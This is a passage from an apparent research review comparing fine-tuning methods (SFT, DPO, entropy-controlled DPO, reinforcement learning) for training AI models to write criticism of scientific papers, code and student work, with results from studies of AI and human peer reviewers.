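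All three depend on a good measure of quality. A rule based on rarity alone would treat D and a reviewer's mistake alike. If the quality threshold came from predicted author replies, as GoodPoint's does, the method would also favour rare comments that authors find easy to accept.

Weighting by rarity can also overshoot. Suppose D and A win equally often against each other, and a developer doubles the weight of every pair that D wins. The DPO loss then has the same optimum as if D won two thirds of the time, which is odds of 2 to 1. With β at 0.1, training to that optimum multiplies D's frequency relative to A by 2^10, or 1,024. D goes from a fifth as common as A to about 200 times as common, which leaves the model as repetitive as if it had favoured A. A weight of about 1.17 would have made the two equally common. A short training run would not reach these end points, but the right weight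 would still depend on β and on the model's starting frequencies.

Another approach rewards variety within a set of answers. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) runs DPO on pairs of sets, preferring a set of differently worded answers to a repetitive one. The answers in the preferred set all have the same meaning, because the varied wording is used to detect false statements. A developer of a reviewing model would have to reward varied substance instead, for instance by preferring a list with A, B and D to a list with three versions of A.

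Entropy-controlled DPO, or H-DPO, changes the penalty itself. Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2025), in *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the fact that the KL penalty has two parts:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = −H(π) + H(π, π_ref)

The first part contains the model's entropy, H(π), which is high when the model spreads its probability over many outputs. The second part, the cross-entropy, is high when the model writes text that the reference model finds unlikely. H-DPO multiplies the entropy by a number α, and the best possible model becomes

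π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1/α) × exp( r(x, y) / (αβ) )

The only change to the DPO loss is that the trained model's log-probabilities are multiplied by αβ instead of β, while the reference model's are still multiplied by β. Plain DPO has an α of 1, and a higher α spreads the probability more evenly across outputs.

In the flood example with D preferred by 0.2, raising α from 1 to 1.2 lowers D's share from 45 to 41 per cent and raises the effective number of concerns from 3.1 to 3.5. Lowering α to 0.8 instead raises D's share to 51 per cent and lowers the effective number of concerns to 2.7.

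Omura and colleagues applied H-DPO to a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. At a temperature of 1, the entropy of its outputs was 1.32 with plain DPO, 1.72 with α at 1.2 and 0.98 with α at 0.8. The best setting depended on the task. On school mathematics, the model got 28.8 per cent of answers correct with α at 0.9, against 26.4 with plain DPO, although scores varied by about two points between training runs. On programming problems, more variety helped because one correct attempt was enough, and the model solved more problems with α at 1.1, but only when it had over 100 attempts at each.

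Criticism resembles the programming case only if someone can easily check each comment. A high α could help a tool that generates a hundred comments on the flood paper and verifies them against the text, but an author who reads five unchecked comments might prefer a lower α.

The formula also shows that a low sampling temperature can easily cancel the benefit. For whole outputs, the ideal H-DPO model is identical to the ideal DPO model sampled at a temperature of α. Sampling an H-DPO model with α = 1.2 at GoodPoint's temperature of 0.7 would be like sampling plain DPO at 0.84 (1.2 × 0.7), which still gives narrower output than plain DPO at a temperature of 1. The match is only approximate in practice, but a developer who wants more varied criticism should try a higher temperature before retraining the model.

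## Are criticisms that no human reviewer made worth having?

A model that produces more novel criticism, as GoodPoint-DPO did, is useful only if the novel points are good. The best evidence comes from Kim and colleagues, whose experts found that AI criticisms no human reviewer had made were about as likely to be correct as the others, though less likely to be highly important. This result is easier to interpret alongside how often human reviewers agree, because a point missing from three reviews may be a mistake or may be one those three reviewers didn't happen to make.

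### How often human reviewers agree

Kim and colleagues compared pairs of items from different human reviewers of the same paper. In 88 per cent of pairs, the two items were about different parts of the paper, in another 8 per cent they were different criticisms of the same part, and in only 3.4 per cent they were the same criticism.

The chance that a criticism matches an item in another person's review is higher, at 26 per cent, because a review contains several items. The average human review had 8.8 items, and if each has an independent 3.4 per cent chance of matching, the chance of at least one match is also 26 per cent.

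The figure of 3.4 per cent is uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from 0 to 7.7 per cent. GPT-5.4 labelled about 6 per cent of the pairs as matches, and Kim and colleagues adjusted that share for the errors the model had made on 164 pairs with known answers. It had wrongly matched 3.2 per cent of the pairs that differed, so roughly half of the apparent agreement between humans may be error. None of the 164 pairs came from two human reviewers, so the adjustment may be inaccurate.

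Decisions about whole papers also depend on who reviews them. The AI conference NeurIPS has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* that the committees disagreed about whether to accept 23 per cent of these papers in 2021 (203 of 882) and 26 per cent in 2014 (43 of 166). Committees that accepted papers at random, at the 2021 acceptance rate, would have disagreed on 35 per cent. In both years, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

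GoodPoint's data come from ICLR, which has never run such an experiment on the same scale. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) used nine years of ICLR scores to simulate a second committee for each paper, and estimated that the two committees would disagree on 20 to 25 per cent of papers. When Huang checked the method against the 2021 experiment, the method somewhat overstated how consistent committees are.

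Two committees can reject a paper for entirely different reasons, so these figures don't measure agreement on individual criticisms. The 2021 experiment's data on ethical concerns come closer. One set of committees flagged 23 papers for such concerns and the other flagged 22, but both sets flagged only 3 of the same papers.

### What a missing match can mean

By a rough calculation, three reviewers leave about 14 reasonable criticisms of a paper unsaid. The calculation assumes that each reviewer picks 8.8 points from the same pool and that all points in the pool are equally likely to be picked. An overlap of 26 per cent between two reviewers then implies a pool of about 34 points (8.8 divided by 0.258), of which three reviewers would together raise about 20.

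On the same assumptions, about 41 per cent of a fourth human reviewer's points would match nothing in the first three reviews. The true share should be higher, because reviewers raise some points much more often than others. Those common points account for most of the overlap, so the rest are less likely to match.

Of the AI reviewers' items, 26 per cent were uncovered, so the AI reviewers were probably more conventional than another human would have been. The margins are wide (16 to 35 per cent for the AI figure), but the comparison suggests that adding any reader normally produces uncovered criticism.

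A match can still be evidence that a criticism is right. Suppose 80 per cent of a model's points are correct, and each of three human reviewers has a 20 per cent chance of making any given correct point and a 5 per cent chance of making any given mistaken one. Then 93 per cent of the points that match at least one reviewer would be correct, compared with 70 per cent of the unmatched ones. The strength of this evidence depends on how much more likely reviewers are to make a correct point than a mistaken one. If they were as likely to repeat the model's misreadings as to notice the same faults, a match would not be evidence that a criticism was right.

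Some researchers pool faults from several sources instead of relying on human reviews alone. Phan Phuoc Loc, Huynh La Viet and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, collected criticisms from human and AI reviews of 600 papers, had a small language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, discard those it judged invalid, and treated the rest as the faults to be found. Human reviews contained 31 per cent of the critical faults in this pool. This is weak evidence that human reviews miss a lot, because it depends on the small model's judgement of which faults were real.

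### How experts rated uncovered criticism

Kim and colleagues had 45 scientists make that decision. The scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 items from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in the physical, biological and health sciences. Each scientist rated papers in their own subfield.

The AI reviews came from GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro. Each model could read the manuscript, supplementary files and any code, and could search the web. The prompt limited each review to five items, all of them significant problems. Kim and colleagues didn't train these models, so their study offers evidence about the value of novel criticism but doesn't show whether SFT or DPO produces more of it.

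For each item, the scientists first judged whether the criticism was correct. If it was, they rated its significance from 0 to 2. If it was at least marginally significant, they also judged whether the evidence for it was sufficient. An item was *fully positive* if it was correct, well supported and rated 2 for significance. On the flood paper, D (the leaking data split) would presumably be fully positive, while C (the undefined symbols) would be correct but only marginally significant.

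| Rating | Uncovered AI items | AI items that match a human's |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 81.8% | 84.4% |
| Highly significant, if correct | 57.6% | 63.5% |
| Sufficient evidence, if correct and at least marginally significant | 93.5% | 93.2% |
| Fully positive | 48.1% | 54.8% |

Criticisms that no human reviewer made were nearly as likely to be correct as those that matched a reviewer's, and the small difference could easily be due to chance. The gap in the example above was more than 20 points, so a match with a human reviewer seems to be much weaker evidence of correctness than one might expect.

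The differences in significance and in fully positive items are larger, and Kim and colleagues report that both are very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). The evidence may be weaker than that, because the percentages are averages over papers, and a simple test for gaps of this size in about 1,400 ratings gives p-values of roughly 0.07 and 0.03.

When a tool ranks its criticisms, it should therefore put matched ones only slightly ahead of the rest. This comparison counts a criticism as matched if even one human reviewer raised it. Points that two or more reviewers raise, like GoodPoint's consensus items, might be further ahead.

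An AI review had 4.2 items on average. If 26 per cent of these were criticisms that no human reviewer made, and 48 per cent of those were rated fully positive, one AI reviewer supplied about one useful new criticism for every two papers.

### Comparison with the best human reviewers

The scientists also named the best and worst human reviewer of each paper, which gives a standard for the AI reviewers.

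| Reviewer | Correct | Average significance (0–2) | Sufficient evidence | Fully positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |

All three models made more mistakes than the top-rated human, but their correct points were more often important. GPT-5.2 had a significantly higher share of fully positive items than that reviewer, and the other two models had about the same share. Even the AI items that no human reviewer raised were fully positive about as often as the top-rated human's items (48.1 and 48.2 per cent).

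This comparison favours the AI reviewers because they were instructed to leave out minor points and the humans were not. The top-rated humans wrote far more, and their reviews earned 544 fully positive ratings in total, compared with 259 for GPT-5.2. An author who wants as many good criticisms as possible would still choose the best human reviewer, but one with time for only five points might choose GPT-5.2.

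The format may also have helped the AI reviewers. Their items included quotations with several sentences of comment on each, while a human item was a single paragraph. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2025), in *Peer reviews of peer reviews*, tested whether length alone makes people rate a review more highly. They padded ten NeurIPS 2022 reviews with repeated summaries and other useless text, which raised the average length from 268 to 755 words. They showed each of 458 experienced reviewers either an original or a padded version. The padded reviews scored 4.29 out of 7 and the originals 3.73. A similar bias could have raised the AI reviewers' ratings relative to the humans'. It should matter less for the comparison between uncovered and matched AI items, since both had the same format.

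The ratings behind both comparisons are noisy. A second scientist rated the items for 27 of the 82 papers. The two agreed on correctness for 86 per cent of items, but because most items were correct, much of that agreement would have occurred by chance (Cohen's kappa was 0.28). They agreed on significance for only 60 per cent of items. Random rating errors tend to hide real differences, so uncovered items could be less reliable than the small gap in correctness suggests.

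### Why human reviewers leave points out

The scientists' written comments suggest two very different reasons why no human reviewer made a given criticism. One is that sometimes nobody had checked the relevant material. Twenty-eight comments praised an AI reviewer for reading the submitted code, and 45 praised its attention to statistics and methods. In a paper on neural networks for quantum physics, GPT-5.2 used the code to show that the main text and the algorithm described the central formula inconsistently. The scientist who rated this criticism was impressed, and admitted to not checking code regularly because it takes too long.

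In other cases, the human reviewers knew that the point didn't matter. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for publishing too little detail for outsiders to repeat the analysis. The scientist who assessed the comment agreed that the details were missing but called the criticism irrelevant, because experiments at CERN keep such material within the collaboration. The most common complaint about the AI reviewers, with 54 comments, was that they didn't know a field's norms. Another 46 comments described demands that were too harsh or outside the paper's scope.

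Some criticisms that no human reviewer made are plainly false. Claude Opus 4.5 claimed that a paper on air pollution had not corrected a known bias in its climate models, although the paper described the correction and gave an equation for it. Kim and colleagues collected 37 comments about this kind of error.

The human reviewers of the flood paper didn't mention F, the broken river gauges. They may not have thought about gauges, or they may have known that the paper's data source already fills such gaps. The paper may also discuss the problem in an appendix that the model overlooked. Counting matches can't distinguish these cases, so someone who knows the field has to check.

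An AI reviewer can also find a real fault and exaggerate its importance. *What Makes a Good AI Review?* (Jin, 2026) compared human reviews of 48 papers on AI safety with reviews from four AI systems. An audit of 200 AI criticisms that matched no human one suggested that many were legitimate. But most of the systems presented between 25 and 55 per cent of their criticisms of accepted papers as serious enough to block acceptance. Jin assumes that accepted papers have no faults this serious, though the conference may have missed some. Jin also had to infer the severity of most systems' criticisms from their wording. Even so, an author told that four out of ten criticisms are fatal will struggle to decide which to address first.

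### More AI reviewers add less than their number suggests

AI reviewers repeat one another more often than human reviewers do (in about 21 per cent of pairs, against 3 per cent), so each additional AI reviewer contributes less. One AI reviewer covered 27 per cent of the human reviewers' items, and three together covered 46 per cent. If the three had overlapped only by chance, they would have covered about 61 per cent.

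Kim and colleagues also used 53 of the papers to simulate panels with different mixes of reviewers. The table shows averages per paper.

| Panel | All items | Items that only one reviewer raised | Fully positive items that only one reviewer raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three humans | 25.8 | 11.5 | 3.9 |
| Two humans and one AI | 21.4 | 10.9 | 3.9 |
| One human and two AIs | 17.1 | 8.5 | 3.5 |
| Three AIs | 12.7 | 3.1 | 1.8 |

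Replacing one human with an AI reviewer did not lower the figure in the last column, and it gave the author fewer items to read. Replacing all three humans cut the number of good items that only one reviewer raised by more than half.

The last column exaggerates the loss to authors, because it doesn't count good criticisms that two reviewers share. The three AI reviewers wrote about 7.5 fully positive items per paper, and about 5.7 of those matched an item from another reviewer on the panel. If two or three reviewers made each shared point, the 5.7 items amount to two or three distinct criticisms, and the author would receive about four good criticisms in total. The same calculation for three humans gives about seven. Some of the remaining difference comes from the limit of five items per AI review.

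Asking one model for a longer list may be a better way to get extra points than adding another model. Kim and colleagues raised the limit for GPT-5.4 from five items to fifteen and scored the results with an AI judge. The model wrote 7.4 items per paper instead of 3.6, and its coverage of the good human criticisms rose from 27 to 42 per cent. The judge rated about 95 per cent of the model's items fully positive under both limits, although it tends to be lenient about significance.

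Automatic filters, which GoodPoint also relied on, seem to remove a larger share of the good criticisms raised by only one reviewer than of those raised by several. In another version of the simulation, GPT-5.4 removed every item that it judged not fully positive. With three AI reviewers, the number of good items that only one reviewer had raised fell by a third, from 1.8 to 1.2, while the number of good shared items fell by about 18 per cent. With three human reviewers, the falls were about 51 per cent for single-reviewer items and 37 per cent for shared ones. A developer who screens a model's output in this way may therefore discard good novel points along with the bad ones.

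### What authors and reviewers gained at AAAI

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from the real use of an AI reviewer at AAAI's 2026 meeting. The system examined each paper in five stages, including one for the experiments and one for correctness, then criticised and revised its own draft review. At least two human reviewers also read each paper. The organisers surveyed authors and committee members and received 5,834 responses about individual reviews.

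When asked whether the AI review had raised important points that the human reviews omitted, 34 per cent of authors agreed and 38 per cent disagreed. The share who agreed is close to what the study by Kim and colleagues would predict. If useful points that no human reviewer made were scattered at random, at about 0.5 per AI review, around 40 per cent of AI reviews would contain at least one. The similarity may be partly luck, because the papers, the AI systems and the questions were different.

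Committee members were more positive when asked whether the AI review had found concerns that a human would have struggled to catch, with 47 per cent agreeing and 21 per cent disagreeing. But 49 per cent also agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 14 per cent said it had changed their evaluation of the paper, which suggests that most of the additional points were not decisive.

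Across the whole survey, respondents rated AI reviews higher than human ones for raising points they had not considered, by 0.61 on a scale from −2 to 2. They also found AI reviews more likely to overemphasise minor issues. The survey was voluntary, and authors returned only 575 questionnaires about AI reviews from a conference that had reviewed 22,977 papers, so people with strong opinions may be overrepresented.

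Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on known errors, which they used a language model to insert into published papers, making 783 flawed versions. The system's reviews identified 64 per cent of the errors, compared with 43 per cent for reviews written from a single prompt. This test doesn't depend on what human reviewers noticed, so finding an error that people would miss counts in full. However, it doesn't measure how many of the system's other comments were wrong, and inserted errors may be easier to find than those a paper's authors made.

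### How far author replies can identify good criticism

GoodPoint's labels come from authors' replies, and authors are not neutral judges of criticism. Goldberg and colleagues measured this at NeurIPS 2022 by asking authors to rate the reviews of their own papers. They found 418 pairs in which the same author had rated two reviews of the same paper, one recommending acceptance and the other rejection. The two reviews in each pair were similar in length and had received similar ratings from people who hadn't written the paper. On a scale from 1 to 7, authors rated the favourable review 1.41 points higher on average. They preferred it in 82 per cent of the pairs, with ties counted as half.

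These authors had nothing to gain from their ratings, which did not affect the decisions on their papers. Authors who reply publicly to reviewers have a tactical reason to concede points, because doing so may persuade a reviewer to raise the score. Goldberg and colleagues did not measure how often authors concede points they privately reject.

Dislike of criticism and the wish for a better score often have opposite effects, but both discourage authors from conceding a criticism like D, because they would have to admit that the main result may be wrong. This adds to the conflict between acceptance and importance described earlier.

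On average, authors don't seem much more lenient than outside experts. Authors accepted 86 per cent of the human comments in GoodPoint's test sample. In the study by Kim and colleagues, experts judged 92 per cent of the top-rated human's items correct and 79 per cent of the lowest-rated human's. GPT-5.4's labels for PaperCritic were much harsher. However, the authors and experts rated papers in different fields, and similar averages don't show that they accept the same comments.

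Opinions about reviews also vary widely between people. When two people in the study by Goldberg and colleagues each rated the same two reviews, they disagreed about which was better roughly 30 per cent of the time, excluding ties, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. Authors also varied more than other groups in how generous they were overall. One author's verdict on one comment is therefore a noisy label, but a model can still learn from thousands of them if the errors are not all in the same direction.

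Authors who judge feedback before submitting a paper have no motive to please reviewers. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PaperDoctor*, gave AI feedback on 30 unfinished papers to the 25 graduate students who were writing them. The students judged 1,299 items and accepted 71 per cent as real issues, close to the 72 per cent of Gemini-3-flash's comments that authors in the GoodPoint study considered valid. PaperDoctor also looks for spelling mistakes, badly placed figures and references that don't exist, which authors can confirm quickly, so the acceptance rate for criticisms that threaten a paper's main result could be quite different.

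## Does the difference appear in feedback on code, student work and AI answers?

In studies of other kinds of feedback, SFT also made models' feedback resemble their training examples, and preference or reward training usually made it more useful. But none of these studies divided feedback into aligned and novel items as GoodPoint did, so they give little direct evidence that DPO leads to new criticism.

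### Paper reviewers on unfamiliar tasks

Ryu and colleagues tested whether PaperCritic, which they had trained only on reviews of ICLR papers, could criticise other kinds of work. They compared the 4-billion-parameter model before training, after SFT, and after reinforcement learning that rewarded both quality and coverage. All scores are percentages.

| Test | Measure | Before training | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
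|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes | Precision | 7.7 | 3.3 | 8.3 |
| Code changes | Recall | 8.9 | 1.0 | 17.0 |
| Code changes | F1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 10.5 |
| Legal contracts | Precision | 13.7 | 9.0 | 14.7 |
| Legal contracts | Recall | 15.0 | 11.5 | 37.3 |
| Legal contracts | F1 | 13.8 | 8.9 | 20.1 |
| Stories | Main problem found | 78 | 74 | 90 |

SFT lowered every score, most of all on code, where the model then made only about 1 per cent of the points that human reviewers had made. The drop on stories could be due to chance, since it was 4 stories out of 100. Reinforcement learning then raised every score above its level before training. Precision rose only slightly above that level, while recall roughly doubled on code and contracts. Some of the gain in recall may come from longer feedback, because the same training also made the model's paper reviews much longer.

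These results suggest that SFT taught the model habits specific to reviewing papers. The same SFT had slightly improved its reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, so these habits carried over to other sciences but not to code or contracts. Ryu and colleagues updated all of the model's parameters over three passes through the SFT data, which may have made it specialise more than lighter training would have.

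The results are weaker evidence about imitating people, because GPT-5.2 wrote most of the high-quality items in the training data. They provide no evidence about DPO, because Ryu and colleagues did not run their DPO model on these tasks. Their reward also gave explicit credit for covering known faults, unlike GoodPoint's preference pairs.

The code test can't detect useful novelty, because a comment counts towards precision only if it matches a human reviewer's. The contracts and stories are better for this because they contain planted faults (about three conflicts with the law in each contract), and finding one counts even if most people would miss it.

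### Sounding like a teacher

The most direct comparison of SFT and DPO for feedback comes from school mathematics. In *Improving the Validity of Automatically Generated Feedback via Reinforcement Learning*, Scarlatos, Smith and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to respond to wrong answers on multiple-choice questions. SFT used feedback that teachers had written for each wrong answer. DPO started from the SFT model and used pairs drawn from one message written by a teacher and three written by language models.

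GPT-4 ranked the messages with a rubric of five yes-or-no criteria: whether the feedback is correct, avoids revealing the answer, suggests a useful next step, diagnoses the student's error and sounds encouraging. A message's score is the share of the five criteria it meets, or zero if it is incorrect. GPT-4 also scored the finished models. The last column of the table shows overlap with the teacher's wording.

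| Feedback from | Correct | Diagnoses the error | Suggests a next step | Encouraging | Rubric score | Overlap (ROUGE-L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Llama 2 before training | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| SFT | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| DPO on ranked pairs | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| DPO on ranked and mismatched pairs | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.23 |

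The SFT model came closest to the teachers' wording, but training did not improve its rubric score. It became more like the teachers on all five qualities, including the two on which they did worse than the untrained model. The teachers were often blunt, and the SFT model became even blunter. DPO reduced the overlap with the teachers' wording and raised the rubric score almost to their level.

DPO raised the rate of correct diagnoses from 0.68 to 0.86. A wrong answer to a multiple-choice question usually has one likely cause, so a correct diagnosis will generally agree with the teacher's. If those ratings are right, the DPO model agreed with teachers more often about what the student had done wrong, although it sounded less like them. The result would then match GoodPoint's contrast, with SFT closer to people and DPO further away, only in how the feedback sounded.

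GPT-4's ratings of whether a diagnosis is correct are fairly unreliable. When two people checked 80 messages, they found that only 56 per cent of those GPT-4 had credited with a correct diagnosis actually had one. As in GoodPoint, the judge had also helped to prepare the training pairs, so its scores may overstate the improvement.

Adding the mismatched pairs raised correctness from 0.70 to 0.77. In each pair, the rejected text is a teacher's message about a different wrong answer, usually to the same question. It sounds right and often contains the right numbers, but it doesn't fit the error. A developer of a paper reviewer could do the same by using real comments on similar papers as the rejected texts. A request for more datasets would teach the model little because it would fit both papers, whereas D, the flood paper's leaking data split, would fit only one.

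### What teaching assistants preferred

Woodrow, Koyejo and Piech (*Improving Generative AI Student Feedback*, 2025) collected preferences from teaching assistants grading real work in a university probability course. For each student's answer, the assistants saw two drafts of feedback, one from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and one from GPT-4o. They could choose a draft, edit it or write their own. When they edited a draft or wrote new feedback, the researchers paired the resulting text with each of the two original drafts and labelled the assistant's version as preferred in both pairs. They retrained the Llama model with DPO after each assignment.

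Ten current or former members of the course staff then rated feedback without knowing its source. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave the DPO model 3.13 for insightfulness and an earlier SFT model 2.82, a statistically significant difference. The two models' feedback sounded about equally natural. The evaluators found the SFT model's feedback specific to the problem, but it often repeated the teaching assistant's solution and didn't discuss other approaches. Within work on teaching, this result is the closest parallel to GoodPoint's claim, since a student with a different but valid method needs more than the teaching assistant's solution.

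The comparison has two weaknesses as a test of that claim. First, the SFT model was trained on feedback from past courses, while the DPO model was also trained on preferences from several assignments, so the models differed in training data as well as objective. Second, GPT-4o read each student's work and listed what was worth mentioning. The Llama model only turned that list into feedback, so DPO had little opportunity to teach it to notice different errors.

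The assistants' choices during the course favoured DPO too, but less clearly. On the first assignment, they chose the SFT model's draft 12.5 per cent of the time and GPT-4o's 16.3 per cent. On the second, they chose the DPO model's draft 29.7 per cent of the time and GPT-4o's 21.1 per cent. The problems changed between assignments and a single assistant graded each problem, so the shift may partly reflect easier problems or differences in the assistants' preferences. On the four assignments without technical faults, assistants wrote their own feedback for between 49 and 71 per cent of answers.

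Woodrow and colleagues also applied most of the rubric from the mathematics study. Only 16 per cent of their DPO model's messages suggested an improvement, half the rate for teachers, whereas DPO had raised the rate to 95 per cent in the mathematics study. Many of the probability students' answers were correct and may have needed no suggestion. But different training preferences probably explain some of the gap, because GPT-4's rubric in the mathematics study explicitly rewarded suggestions, while Woodrow's teaching assistants were free to choose feedback without them.

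### Can DPO find something better than its examples?

*Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (Yin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) proposes a general rule for when DPO should help. If tests can verify that a solution is the best possible, SFT on such solutions should be enough. If there may be better solutions that nobody has found, SFT followed by DPO should work better than SFT alone, because DPO lets the model move beyond the preferred examples. Criticism would fall under the second case, since nobody has a complete list of a paper's faults.

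Their argument uses an example in which a model gives three answers probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, and the only training pair ranks the first answer above the second. SFT ends with all the probability on the first answer. DPO reaches a loss of zero as soon as the second answer's probability is zero, so it can end with probabilities of 0.2, 0 and 0.8. If the third answer is the best, the model has surpassed its training data.

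However, the loss would also be zero at 0.8, 0 and 0.2, so it does not favour the third answer for being good. Yin and colleagues expect the probability to go to whatever output the model already made most likely, through the squeezing effect described earlier. In their measurements on code efficiency, DPO lowered the probability of every kind of answer they tracked, including answers more efficient than the chosen ones.

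They tested the rule by training six models to write code for six goals. The table shows how many models did better with each method. For every goal except security, the score is the share of 500 problems where at least one of five attempts both worked and had the desired quality.

| Goal | Best solution verifiable? | SFT better | SFT then DPO better | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Yes | 5 | 0 | 1 |
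| Security | Yes | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| No signs of poor structure | Yes | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Efficiency | No | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Simplicity | No | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Conciseness | No | 2 | 4 | 0 |

The results support the first half of the rule fairly well, but not the second. On the three open-ended goals, each method won nine of the 18 comparisons. DPO's four wins on efficiency were by one or two problems each, while its largest loss was by 13.

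Yin and colleagues' case for DPO is stronger if only working solutions count. Among those, the share with the desired quality was higher after DPO in 14 of 18 comparisons. DPO seems to have improved the quality that the pairs rewarded but also made some of the code stop working. A reviewing model could similarly become more specific or more original and make more mistakes. The novel rate would reflect those mistakes only if the success test detected them. These results are about writing code, and criticising code may be different.

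Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied feedback on code in *Beyond Correct Patches*, but compared DPO only with the untrained model and their own variant, DPO-F+. They used 6,284 pairs of feedback on beginners' programs. The preferred feedback in each pair had to lead to code that passed every test, and GPT-4 had to rate it at least 4 out of 5 on average across seven qualities. When 200 developers picked the best of three responses, they chose DPO-F+ 54 per cent of the time, and plain DPO and the untrained model 23 per cent each.

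Plain DPO therefore made almost no difference that developers valued, even with carefully filtered pairs. It is unclear why the DPO-F+ variant did so much better. DPO-F+ adds a score from a separate reward model to each side of a pair. Fang and colleagues say this gives more weight to pairs in which one response is clearly better, but their published formula gives those pairs less weight. DPO reduces the influence of pairs the model appears to have learned already, and the formula treats a pair with a large reward gap as if it were one of them.

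### Faults that people had missed

Unlike the studies above, the older *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) measured how often a model found a fault that people had overlooked. The researchers trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to criticise code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code and described them, then ranked several critiques of the altered code. A reward model learned to predict their rankings, and reinforcement learning trained CriticGPT to earn high rewards.

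The contractors damaged the work itself, not the criticism as in GoodPoint's corruption pairs. They therefore knew of at least one real fault in each program and could easily reward a critique that found it, even if a typical reviewer would rarely notice it. The equivalent for papers would be to add a leaking data split to a sound flood paper and reward the model for finding it. Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse in automatic tests. McAleese and colleagues suspect this was because people agreed less about which critique was better when they had no known bug to look for.

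CriticGPT found more inserted bugs than contractors with a median of five years' Python experience, who typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. In another test, it reviewed ChatGPT answers, mostly not about code, that one person had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, people who read its critique substantially lowered the answer's rating in 24 per cent of cases. When a second person rated answers that had been rated flawless, without seeing a critique, they lowered the rating substantially in 6 per cent of cases.

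This is good evidence that a trained critic can find faults no person had reported, although the gap between 24 and 6 per cent overstates the benefit. The first group included only answers that CriticGPT had criticised, and some raters may have marked down a good answer because the critique sounded confident.

CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial points much more often than people did, though less often than ChatGPT. Contractors who worked with it wrote more thorough critiques than contractors alone and made fewer false claims than the model alone.

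Reinforcement learning alone did not always make the critic more thorough. CriticGPT could be less thorough than ChatGPT on bugs that people had previously detected, because it made fewer and safer claims. To counter this, McAleese and colleagues selected from 28 candidate critiques by reward plus a bonus for each passage criticised. With a larger bonus, the critic found more real bugs but also reported more false ones. This means a setting chosen after training can affect how much a critic reports beyond the obvious, which makes it harder to attribute novelty to the training method. The study had no SFT critic for comparison.

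### Rewarding criticism that improves the answer

Several newer studies measure the quality of a criticism by whether another model gives a better answer after reading it. A criticism can score well even if no person would have made it.

*RefCritic* and *Critique-RL* found different effects of SFT on mathematics problems. *RefCritic* (2025) fine-tuned critics on about 10,000 examples. They became good at judging whether a solution was right, but their feedback hardly improved the revised solutions and sometimes helped less than a model's criticism of its own work. In *Critique-RL*, adding an SFT critic raised accuracy on one mathematics test by 7.3 points for a 3-billion-parameter model and 6.1 points for a 7-billion-parameter one, but SFT critics could lower accuracy on another test. For the smaller model, critics trained with the paper's reinforcement learning method outperformed SFT critics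 by an average of 7.1 points across three tests.

*Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of deciding which critiques are good. In one, a language model chose the better critique from each pair, and DPO trained critics on those choices. In the other, a model wrote five revisions of its answer after reading each critique, and the critique's reward was the share of revisions that a judge preferred to the original answer. The scores below are this share on new questions, with GPT-4 as the judge.

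| Critic | Before this training | DPO on judged critiques | Reward from revised answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 70.8% | 72.3% | 81.1% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 73.5% | 73.5% | 81.9% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 75.8% | 72.9% | 84.3% |
| Auto-J, 13 billion | 69.7% | 74.2% | 78.8% |
| UltraCM, 13 billion | 63.6% | 73.8% | 78.8% |

DPO on judged critiques raised the average by only 2.7 points, to 73.3 per cent, and most of the gain came from the two critics that started lowest. Answering models that revised their work without a critic scored 72.6 per cent. Training critics with a reward based on the revised answers raised the average by 10.3 points. It also produced more accurate revised answers than DPO on ten tests of reasoning, knowledge and programming, so the gain doesn't depend only on GPT-4's judgements.

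Critiques that a judge rates highly apparently don't always help, which could also be a problem for GoodPoint's quality filter. But Yu and colleagues changed the loss as well as the labels, replacing DPO's comparisons with a formula that uses each critique's exact reward, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of better labels from that of a different loss.

*Closing the Loop* (2024) also based preferences on revisions, but of student essays, with language models playing the students. Scientific papers would be harder, because a useful revision may require a new experiment. For the flood paper, though, someone could split the data by flood and rerun the evaluation. D would then earn a high reward if the accuracy fell, while C, the request to define some symbols, would change no result.

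*ReCrit* (2026), a related study of how models respond to criticism, found little difference between SFT and DPO. It measured the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter model's answers after the model received criticism. Average accuracy was 38.2 per cent before training, 39.1 after SFT and 40.4 after DPO, but 51.5 after reinforcement learning designed around how the answer changed.

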